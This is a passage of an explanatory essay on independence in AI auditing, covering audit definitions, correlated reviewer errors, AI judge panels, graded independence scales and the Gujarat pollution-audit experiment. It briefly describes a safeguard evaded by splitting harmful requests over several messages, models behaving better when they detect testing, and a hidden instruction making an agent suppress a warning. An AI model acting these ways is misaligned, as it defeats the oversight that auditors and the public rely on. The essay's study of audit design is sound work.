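# Independence in AI assurance and auditing when the reviewer can be wrong

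## What an independent review of an AI system is, and how a reviewer can fail

In an independent review of an AI system, someone who did not build the system examines it, or the company behind it, and reports a judgement to people who cannot check for themselves. Company accounts and aircraft have long had such reviews, and AI is now getting them quickly. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is also no settled test of who counts as independent, and the one-page White House accord behind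 the pledge leaves that open, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* pointed out.

A company that checks its own work has a reason to judge it leniently, so most of the debate about independence concerns money and loyalty. But a reviewer with no such reason can still be wrong, and the two problems mostly need different remedies.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that operates it. An audit also requires a qualified party to systematically examine an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and to conclude whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets a stated standard. A benchmark score by itself is therefore an evaluation but not an audit, because it comes with no criterion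 for passing and no conclusion.

Assurance is the justified confidence that people hope an audit will give them in a claim they cannot check themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "assurance" for a kind of review that covers the process of building a system as well as the results, continues throughout the system's life, and aims more at improvement than at blame. The first sense is more useful for asking how reviewers fail, because a review can follow every step of a good process and still leave people more confident than they should be.

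The reviewer is the person, team, firm or AI system that does the examining, and the auditee is the company, team or system being examined. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) sets out the usual convention for classifying audits. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty or someone it hires does the audit, as when a public agency checks a facial recognition system it is buying. In a third-party audit, "ostensibly independent" outsiders are engaged to do the work.

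Under that convention, a firm that the developer picks and pays is a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes it as a second party and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter, and treats an audit by an outside contractor without robust safeguards against conflicts of interest as a form of self-assessment. Kim and colleagues define a third party more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes a colleague from another department, but Brundage and colleagues consider a company's internal audit function, on its own, too close to give credible assurance. The auditors whom the six companies hire in December could fall into any of the three classes, depending on the definition used.

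The strict definitions have a drawback, though, because an outsider with no contract usually has no access to confidential information. Brundage and colleagues point out that such an outsider may have the credibility the company lacks but not enough of the company's extensive knowledge.

### One review, from scope to report

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot with a safeguard, a separate program that reads users' messages and blocks requests for help in making chemical weapons. The developer claims that no more than 2 in 100 such requests get through, and hires an outside firm to check. (The case and all its figures are invented.)

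The safeguard has a fault that nobody at either firm knows about yet. It reads each message alone, so a user who spreads a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages often gets an answer. It lets through 1 in 100 harmful requests made in a single message, but 31 in 100 split requests. If one harmful request in ten arrives split, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 31 = 4 in 100, twice what the developer claims.

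The developer and reviewer first agree on the scope of the review. The developer suggests testing single messages, and the reviewer agrees. Both may think of a request as one message, or the reviewer may have doubts but want the contract. An outsider reading the final scope could not tell which. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers today can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use confidential information, and that a narrow scope lets a company technically keep a promise while critical risks go unexamined. They want reviewers to be free to widen the scope during the review.

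A reviewer also needs access, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send queries and read the outputs. White-box access also lets the reviewer inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. In the invented case, information matters most, because one page of design notes showing that the safeguard checks messages one at a time would probably reveal the fault. Time is often short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Under AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often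 needs 20 business days or more.

The reviewer then writes 500 single-message requests and sends them to the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues ask whether such a test measures what it claims to measure and resembles real use, and they want safeguards tested against determined attackers. Single-message requests resemble only part of real use. The results can also mislead if the developer supplied a version with stricter settings than its customers get, or if the chatbot detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, a worry that NPR found among evaluators.

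Five of the 500 replies plainly help with a weapon, and eight more contain general chemistry of the kind found in any textbook. A reviewer who counts only the five plain cases gets a rate of 1 in 100 and passes the safeguard. A reviewer who counts all thirteen gets 2.6 in 100 and fails it. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, meaning that the reviewer writes down the questions, measures and criteria before seeing results. This makes it harder to bend a criterion to suit a client, but two reviewers can still choose different criteria.

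Last, the reviewer drafts a report and shows it to the developer, which may correct factual errors. This is fair, but a plain sentence about a fault can also become a vague one about "limited circumstances" at this stage. Brundage and colleagues would limit the developer's comments to fixed points in the process and keep a record of them. They note that readers can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

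### The accountants' account of independence

The international code of ethics for accountants, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025), splits independence into two parts. Independence of mind means that a reviewer can express a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the reviewer's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. The second part is needed because other people can't observe a reviewer's state of mind. The firm in the invented case might never think about its fee and still lack independence in appearance.

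The code then names five kinds of threat, and reviewers of AI already supply examples of most of them.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the reviewer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to reliance on a single AI company for contracts, shares in the company under review, and the prospect of a later job there.
- Self-review: the reviewer relies on earlier work by itself or its own firm without judging it properly. This would arise if the firm testing the safeguard had advised on its design a year before.
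- Advocacy: the reviewer promotes the client's position until its objectivity suffers. The consulting firm Accenture comes close to this. It supplies Anthropic with embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and NPR reported that it also has a separate business relationship to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the reviewer too sympathetic. The nonprofit evaluator METR has disclosed, in a report that NPR cited, that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff.
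- Intimidation: actual or perceived pressure deters the reviewer from acting objectively. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recounted what evaluators had told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Bauer-Kahan's remark is second-hand and does not show how often anyone has kept quiet. METR's disclosures show that ties exist, but not that they distorted any findings. An accountant who identifies a threat must decide whether it is at an acceptable level. If it is not, the accountant must remove its cause, apply safeguards or give up the work.

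IESBA separately lists biases that can affect judgement, including confirmation bias (giving more weight to evidence that fits an existing belief), groupthink, and automation bias (tending to favour the output of an automated system even when there is reason to doubt it). A reviewer can have any of these biases without a tie to the client. IESBA suggests addressing them through expert advice, consultation and training, whereas the remedy for a shareholding is to sell the shares.

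### The engineers' account

Engineers divide independence differently. IEEE 1012 (the current edition is IEEE, 2025) is a standard for verification and validation, which means checking that a product meets its requirements and serves its intended use. It divides independence into technical, managerial and financial independence. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide based on the 2012 edition, requires all three "both in reality and perceptions", which is close to the accountants' independence of mind and in appearance.

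NASA runs a programme of independent verification and validation for its own software, and it gives working definitions of three kinds of independence. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the review and chooses what to test, which techniques to use and what schedule to follow. Financial independence means that an organisation other than the developer controls the review budget. Technical independence means that the reviewers assess the work using their own expertise, without relying on the developer.

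The invented review falls short on all three. The developer pays, the developer proposed the scope, and the reviewer adopted the developer's idea of what a harmful request looks like. None of the five threats covers that last failing, which is the one that hid the fault. The US National Academies, in a study of the Space Shuttle's software, called independence the most misunderstood feature of this kind of review, and reducing it to who pays would be one way to misunderstand it.

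Some experience supports the technical side of independence. NASA's software engineering handbook reports that problems on the Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had been involved, and that new tools and perspectives turn up new problems in such systems. NASA is describing the value of its own programme and gives no count of these problems, but the mechanism is plausible. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists "methodological independence" among the things outside assessors may add.

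Independence in the full sense, then, is freedom from ties that would change what a reviewer looks for, finds or reports, and also freedom from the auditee's own sources of error. (The second half matters just as much between two reviewers, who can both miss the same fault.)

### Three failures, and two kinds of error

A reviewer can miss a fault, find a fault but not report it, or raise a false alarm by reporting a fault that isn't there. A reader of the report cannot tell a miss from a withheld finding, because in both cases the report mentions no fault. False alarms get less attention, but they also do harm. A developer who mistakes the eight textbook answers for leaks will tighten the safeguard until it blocks chemistry students. In the invented case, the strict reviewer would have correctly concluded that the safeguard breaks its limit, but for the wrong reason, and the split requests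 would still get through. Charnock and colleagues argue that poor access produces both misses and false alarms, because reviewers without time or context cannot investigate further or rerun a doubtful test.

Errors also differ in their pattern. Bias is error that leans one way. Noise is scatter: different reviewers, or the same reviewer on different days, get different answers about the same thing. Suppose five honest firms each send 500 fresh single-message requests, and count 3, 5, 4, 8 and 5 plain leaks. Their average is 1 in 100 and the truth is 4 in 100, so the bias is 3 percentage points. Chance alone gives each firm's estimate a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.44 points. The two combine by a standard formula:

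average squared error = bias² + noise² = 3² + 0.44² ≈ 9.2

The square root of that, the typical total error, is 3.03 points. If each firm sends 5,000 requests, ten times as many, the noise falls to 0.14 points but the total error falls only to 3.00, because the firms are still measuring the wrong thing, just more precisely.

All five firms pass the safeguard but are wrong. Brundage and colleagues use the term inter-rater reliability for the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. It is worth having, but it measures only noise, and auditors can agree closely however large their shared bias is. Real reviews have more noise than this one. Judging replies adds some, and Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds more sources of variance. Bias can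 also grow slowly without anyone deciding on it, which is called drift.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A reviewer paid from such a pool could be free of conflicts of interest if the developer could not refuse it access the next year and nobody on the team owned shares in the company or had friends there.

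| What goes wrong in the invented review | Does removing the conflicts cure it? |
| --- | --- |
| The reviewer suspects split requests but accepts a narrow scope to win the contract | Yes, mostly |
| The reviewer finds the fault and softens it in the report | Yes, mostly |
| The reviewer has four days and runs out of time | Only if the reviewer also gains control of the schedule |
| The reviewer never thinks of split requests | No |
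| The reviewer counts textbook chemistry as help with a weapon | No, if it is an honest reading |
| One sample of 500 requests yields 3 leaks and another yields 8 | No |

Removing conflicts of interest could make reviewers more likely to miss some faults, because people with the skill to review a system often have ties to its developer. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths professionally with those they review. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and that excluding all of them might leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, they propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company being audited and requiring everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. In the invented case,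 a former employee of the developer who remembered how the safeguard reads messages might find the fault in an afternoon, but a strict independence rule would keep that person off the team.

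## What a second reviewer adds when both can miss the same fault

### What a clean report is worth

A report that mentions no fault should leave its reader less worried, but how much less depends on the reviewer. Suppose that 20% of the AI systems sent for review have a serious fault. The reviewer finds 70% of these faults and reports 80% of those it finds, while the rest disappear under pressure or soft wording. On systems without a fault, the reviewer raises a false alarm 5% of the time. (These figures are illustrative.)

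Out of 1,000 systems, 200 have a fault. The reviewer finds 140 of the faults and reports 112, so 88 faulty systems get a clean report. Of the 800 sound systems, 40 get a false alarm and 760 get a clean report. That makes 848 clean reports, and 88 of them, or about 10%, are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts the calculation in one line:

Pr(fault | clean report) = (0.2 × 0.44) / (0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

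The 0.44 is the chance that a faulty system gets a clean report, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8.

A clean report roughly halves the chance of a fault, from 20% to 10%. If the reviewer reported everything it found, a clean report would lower the chance to about 7%. The finding rate and the reporting rate multiply, so raising the reporting rate from 80% to 100% helps exactly as much as raising the finding rate from 70% to 87.5%. But full reporting helps little if the reviewer finds few faults. If a reviewer reports everything but finds only 10% of faults, its clean report lowers the chance only to 19%, which tells a reader almost nothing. Reports of a fault also call for some caution, because 40 of the original reviewer's 152 are false alarms.

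### A second opinion

One remedy is to hire a second reviewer as good as the first. If the two reviewers' reports were unrelated, two clean reports would lower the chance of a fault to about 5%. If the second report always matched the first, the chance would stay at 10%. Real pairs presumably fall between these two cases.

To see where, leave reporting aside and look only at misses. Let reviewer A miss a fault with probability pA and reviewer B with probability pB. Then

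Pr(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If we score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, the covariance of the two scores is Pr(both miss) − pA·pB. Dividing this by the product of the standard deviations, √(pA(1 − pA)) and √(pB(1 − pB)), gives ρ.

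If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0, then 1% of faults get past both. If ρ is 0.44, the share is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. When both reviewers have the same miss rate p, reviewer B catches a fault that reviewer A missed with probability (1 − p)(1 − ρ). In this example, that is 90% when ρ is 0 but only about 50% when ρ is 0.44. The same calculation applies when A is the developer's own team, since an outside review is only useful for faults that the developer has missed.

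In the example of the 1,000 systems, suppose the two reviewers' misses on faulty systems had a correlation of 0.44 and their false alarms were unrelated. The chance of a fault after two clean reports would then be about 8%, and the second reviewer would add about half the benefit that an independent one would.

For a larger panel, survey statisticians have a convenient summary, the effective number of independent reviewers:

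effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n reviewers have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. The panel is therefore only as informative as a smaller panel of independent reviewers. As n grows, the size of that equivalent panel approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.44 a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent reviewers.

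### Nine AI judges worth about two votes

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for audits of AI systems. The closest well-documented figures are for the AI models that developers now routinely use to judge text when evaluating other models.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli took the majority answer as correct. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

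All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. Nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

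Using models from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.44 when they came from the same developer and 0.39 when they didn't, and the three most closely correlated pairs were all from different developers. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike. People also share errors, though apparently less than models do. By a rough estimate, ten human answers to the same questions were worth four to six independent ones.

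Later work rounds the result to nine judges being worth two votes. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) derive a correlation of 0.44 from that rounded figure, slightly above the 0.391 Kohli found for the sentence pairs. Kohli did find 0.44 on another test, in which the models chose the better of two replies and each question had a fixed right answer. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, both would miss the same 4.5% of faults at a correlation of 0.391 and about 5% at 0.44, so the rounding makes little difference.

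It is less certain that the figure applies to audits. The judges only labelled sentence pairs, which takes seconds and gives them no chance to investigate, and newer models have overtaken all nine. On ambiguous pairs the "correct" answer is just the majority opinion of 100 people, although even where at least 80 of them agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent ones. The correlation also varies between panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts it at 0.206 for ten other AI judges, which makes them worth 3.51 independent ones. It seems reasonable to expect AI reviewers to miss some of the same faults, but less reasonable to assume a correlation of 0.44.

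### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, any given two should fail together once in a million runs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 finished versions had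 to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the same tests. Independent failures at their individual rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

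A common background doesn't explain this well, because programs from different universities shared faults. One program from Virginia and one from California both failed the same 325 tests. The specification doesn't seem to explain it either, since Knight and Leveson had taken it from an earlier experiment and cleaned it up. Some of the mistakes were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

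The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and there was only one application. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications, though they noted that their most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the pair accused them of misdescribing it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that later experiments also found dependent failures.

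Their review also covers a part of the original result that is often left out. Knight and Leveson calculated how every possible trio of the 27 programs would have performed under majority voting, and on average the trios were about ten times as reliable as single programs. That improvement is much smaller than independence would imply, and some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

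### Why reviewers who share nothing still miss the same faults

Theory from the same years explains how people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. They defined the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the proportion of programmers, among all who might have done the job, whose programs would fail on x.

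Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same idea to people and procedures that look for faults. For a reviewer, θ is the chance of missing a particular fault. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that fault with probability θ². Averaging over all faults gives

Pr(both miss) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

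The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find, which is hardly ever true. So two reviewers drawn from the same pool will miss more faults together than independence predicts, even if they share no employer, tool or acquaintance.

Suppose there are ten equally common faults. Each reviewer has a 5% chance of missing any one of the first nine and a 55% chance of missing the tenth. The average miss rate is 10%, so if misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss 1% of faults. They actually both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%.

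This matters even more when one of the two is the developer. If the developer's own team has the same strengths and weaknesses as the outside reviewer, it removes most of the easy faults, and 55% of the faults it leaves are hard. An outside reviewer who misses 10% of faults in general will then miss 32.5% of those that remain. A reviewer's success rate on faults in general is therefore likely to overstate how well they will do in a real audit.

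Making the reviewers work differently can reduce how often they both miss the same fault. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each method have its own difficulties, θA and θB. The extra term is then the covariance between the two, which can be negative if faults that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose reviewer B uses a method that finds the tenth fault easy (5% missed) and the ninth hard (55% missed). B still misses 10% of faults on average, but the two reviewers now both miss only 0.75%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

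Littlewood and his colleagues doubted that anyone could often achieve this when writing programs, but thought it more plausible when looking for faults. It would work for the invented chatbot safeguard, because reading the design notes could reveal the fault that single-message tests always miss. It seems better to ask a prospective second reviewer what they will do that the first one didn't than to ask only who pays them.

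Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could describe shared failure, because the chance of failing together varies between inputs. The value of ρ in the two-reviewer formula is an average over the particular mix of faults tested, so a developer with an unusual system may face quite a different value.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Reviewers can also fail together because of something they share, just as two pumps with separate motors will both stop if the one power supply they both use fails. In reliability engineering, the beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that come from such a common cause.

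Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to an auditee and an AI reviewer that share parts such as a model family, a set of tools or a safeguard. With probability γ, a shared part makes both of them miss the fault. Otherwise each misses it separately with probability q. This gives:

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

Pr(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ)q²

beta factor = γ / p

With p at 10% and ρ at 0.44, γ is about 4.6% and the beta factor is 0.46, so nearly half of a reviewer's misses have a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare this with IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. Under that standard, the expected beta factor is between 0.005 and 0.05 for programmable equipment that engineers have deliberately made diverse.

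In this model, adding reviewers soon stops helping. Extra reviewers who share the same part remove the separate misses, but the miss rate can't fall below γ, so even an unlimited number of them would miss 4.6% of faults. A single reviewer who shared nothing with the developer could do better. Ghanem and Al-Bander emphasized this argument but have since qualified it in response to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations.

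Toeda's point is that two reviewers' results can't reveal whether there is such a floor. Suppose that the correlation comes from faults whose difficulty varies smoothly, with no common cause at all. The smooth model can match the common-cause model exactly for one reviewer and for two, and the models part ways only from the third reviewer on:

| Reviewers, each missing 10% | All miss, if a common cause is at work | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly |
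| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

Kohli's panel is large enough for a rough check of the two models. If we treat the nine judges as interchangeable, with an average error rate of 32.5% and a correlation of 0.391, the common-cause model implies that all nine will be wrong on about 16% of items and all nine right on 12%. The smooth model implies about 5% and 29%, and Kohli counted 5.1% and 29.0%. So for that panel and task, assuming that items range from easy to hard fits the data much better than assuming a shared part that makes every judge fail at once.

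Kohli attributes only a small part of the panel's shortfall to difficulty, but measures an item's difficulty by how much people disagree about it. Items that people find easy may still be hard for language models in general, and difficulty for the models is what matters in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

If difficulty is the main reason for shared misses in audits too, adding reviewers of the same kind would keep helping, but slowly, and could produce more false alarms. Nine such reviewers would miss about as many faults as two independent ones. If each of the nine wrongly flagged 5% of sound systems, independently of the others, and a single report were enough to count as a finding, together they would flag 37% of sound systems. A common cause probably still explains the shared misses for some faults. For example, a hidden instruction that tricks one copy of a model could well trick every copy.

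### Grading independence on three scales

Ghanem and Al-Bander's main proposal, first published in September 2026, is to grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales instead of treating it as a yes-or-no property. One scale covers who controls the reviewer, and another covers which components the reviewer's AI tools share with the auditee's system.

| Grade | Who controls the reviewer | What the reviewer's tools share with the auditee |
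| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | The same model and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version |
| 2 | A separate organisation, which the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A third party such as a regulator or insurer, which appoints and pays the reviewer and can enforce access | No learned component; the reviewer also gets its data by a separate route |

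The third scale grades evidence by who could have altered it unnoticed, from the system's own account of itself at the bottom to records that even the company hosting the system could not have faked at the top. If either side won't disclose what its tools run on, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the auditee's own model on the auditee's own account of events, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify the rule by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weakness, whether that is a reviewer who will sign anything, a tool with the same blind spot, or a log that someone can rewrite.

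They then assign numbers to the scales. If a fault that the developer missed leaves usable evidence, the chance that an audit exposes it is the chance that the reviewer's tools catch it times the chance that the reviewer reports it, as in the Bayes example. An internal team reports 60% of what it catches, an outside firm 90%, and a reviewer appointed by a third party 100%. Tools that share the auditee's exact model catch 9.9% of the missed faults, and tools that share nothing catch 85.9%.

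On these numbers, an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family exposes 0.9 × 9.9%, or 8.9%, of the missed faults. An internal team with unrelated tools exposes 51.6%, nearly six times as many. These figures are for the kinds of fault each reviewer handles worst, such as a hidden instruction that makes an AI agent suppress a warning. If an operator rewrites a log, the outside firm exposes it 90% of the time and the internal team 60%, because both can detect the change from tamper-evident records and differ only in their willingness to report it.

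### How far the ranking depends on the assumptions

If the model is right, many companies are spending money on the wrong kind of independence. But Ghanem and Al-Bander say they chose its inputs instead of measuring them, and they warn against quoting the results as detection rates for any real system.

The internal team ranks above the outside firm only if its tools catch more than 1.5 times as many of the missed faults, because the outside firm reports 90% of what it catches and the internal team reports 60%. The assumed figure is 8.7 times, which follows from setting the beta factor at 0.90 for a shared model and 0.05 for unrelated tools. The 0.05 is the top of the range for diverse electronics in IEC 61508, and nobody has shown that AI reviewers can achieve a value that low.

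| Assumption about the tools | Outside firm, related model | Internal team, unrelated tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghanem and Al-Bander's chosen values | 8.9% | 51.6% |
| The same, but unrelated tools do no better than models from different vendors | 8.9% | 30.6% |
| Kohli's correlations for models from the same and from different developers | 46% | 33% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated the middle row themselves as a check, and the internal team is still well ahead in it. The last row uses Kohli's correlations of 0.44 and 0.39 in the formula (1 − p)(1 − ρ), with p still at 10% and the results multiplied by the same reporting rates, and there the outside firm is ahead.

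This doesn't refute the original ranking. Kohli's related models were siblings, such as a large and a small version from one developer, and an outside firm running the auditee's exact model would presumably catch less. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports correlations of only 0.36 to 0.39 between two AI judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Those figures also put the outside firm ahead. However, an attacker who picks the fault will pick one that defeats the whole model family, and an average correlation is a poor guide to that case. The answer probably differs by type of fault, and only tests with known faults can settle it.

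The model also leaves out some of what an outside firm brings. In the model, human staff decide whether to report what an AI tool has found but never test anything themselves, so a firm with good engineers gets no credit for them. The model has no penalty for false alarms either, so a tool that flagged everything would get a perfect score. This is why Ghanem and Al-Bander want reviewers to publish a measured false-alarm rate along with the share of faults they find.

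The lowest-grade rule also compares grades from different scales. Each scale ranks its grades, but the scales share no common unit, so a 2 for control may not be worth as much as a 2 for shared components. The internal team with unrelated tools is graded 1, 3 and 3, so it gets an overall 1. An audit graded 2, 2 and 2 gets an overall 2, although in the model it exposes fewer faults in its worst case, 45.8% against 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest 2, 2 and 2 as the minimum for high-risk systems, which the internal team would fail to meet.

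The result also depends on the boundaries between grades. If a committee split self-review into two grades, one for review by the system itself and one for review by its operators, every higher grade for control would move up by one. The internal team would then have grades of 2, 3 and 3 and an overall grade of 2, with no change to the team, its tools or its evidence.

There is still a good case for some rule that lowers the overall grade when one part of an audit is weak. In the model, a reviewer with the top grades for control and tools, but only the provider's ordinary logs to read, exposes at least 86% of the faults that those logs record and none of the faults that need tamper-evident records. Averaging the three grades would make that audit look strong. Across all 64 possible combinations of grades, averaging overstated the worst-case result in 92% of cases, taking the lowest grade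 overstated it in 27%, and multiplying the grades overstated it in 16%. These results alone don't justify choosing the lowest-grade rule. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep it partly because it is easy to read, and they ask reviewers to publish all three grades next to the lowest one.

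## Experiments and surveys on reviewers who depend on the company they review

Ghanem and Al-Bander had to assume how often dependent and independent reviewers report the faults they catch. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for reviews of AI. The best similar measurements come from western India, where economists compared pollution auditors' reports on factories with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

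### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and send the results to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme had serious safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report, and it could close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

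Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said 10,000 to 15,000 would buy a report. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried out a different arrangement for two years, in partnership with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

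- The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

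Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants still under the old rules. The auditors of these plants had no warning that this could happen. Duflo and colleagues therefore had two readings of the same pollutant at the same outlet, one from the plant's auditor and one from a college with no reason to please the plant.

The legal limit for dust in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of readings as within the limit, and 73% as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat measurements, 59% were over the limit and 19% were in that band. Two innocent explanations for the auditors' cluster of readings just under the limit don't fit these results. If plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that plants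 already met, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too.

The repeat measurements also included more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors seem to have overstated pollution at clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

The pattern was similar across all the pollutants:

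| Readings for all pollutants | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the limit, according to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Of the readings that auditors put within the limit, share really over it | at least 34% | at least 8% |
| Of the readings really over the limit, share that auditors reported as over | at most 35% | at most 86% |

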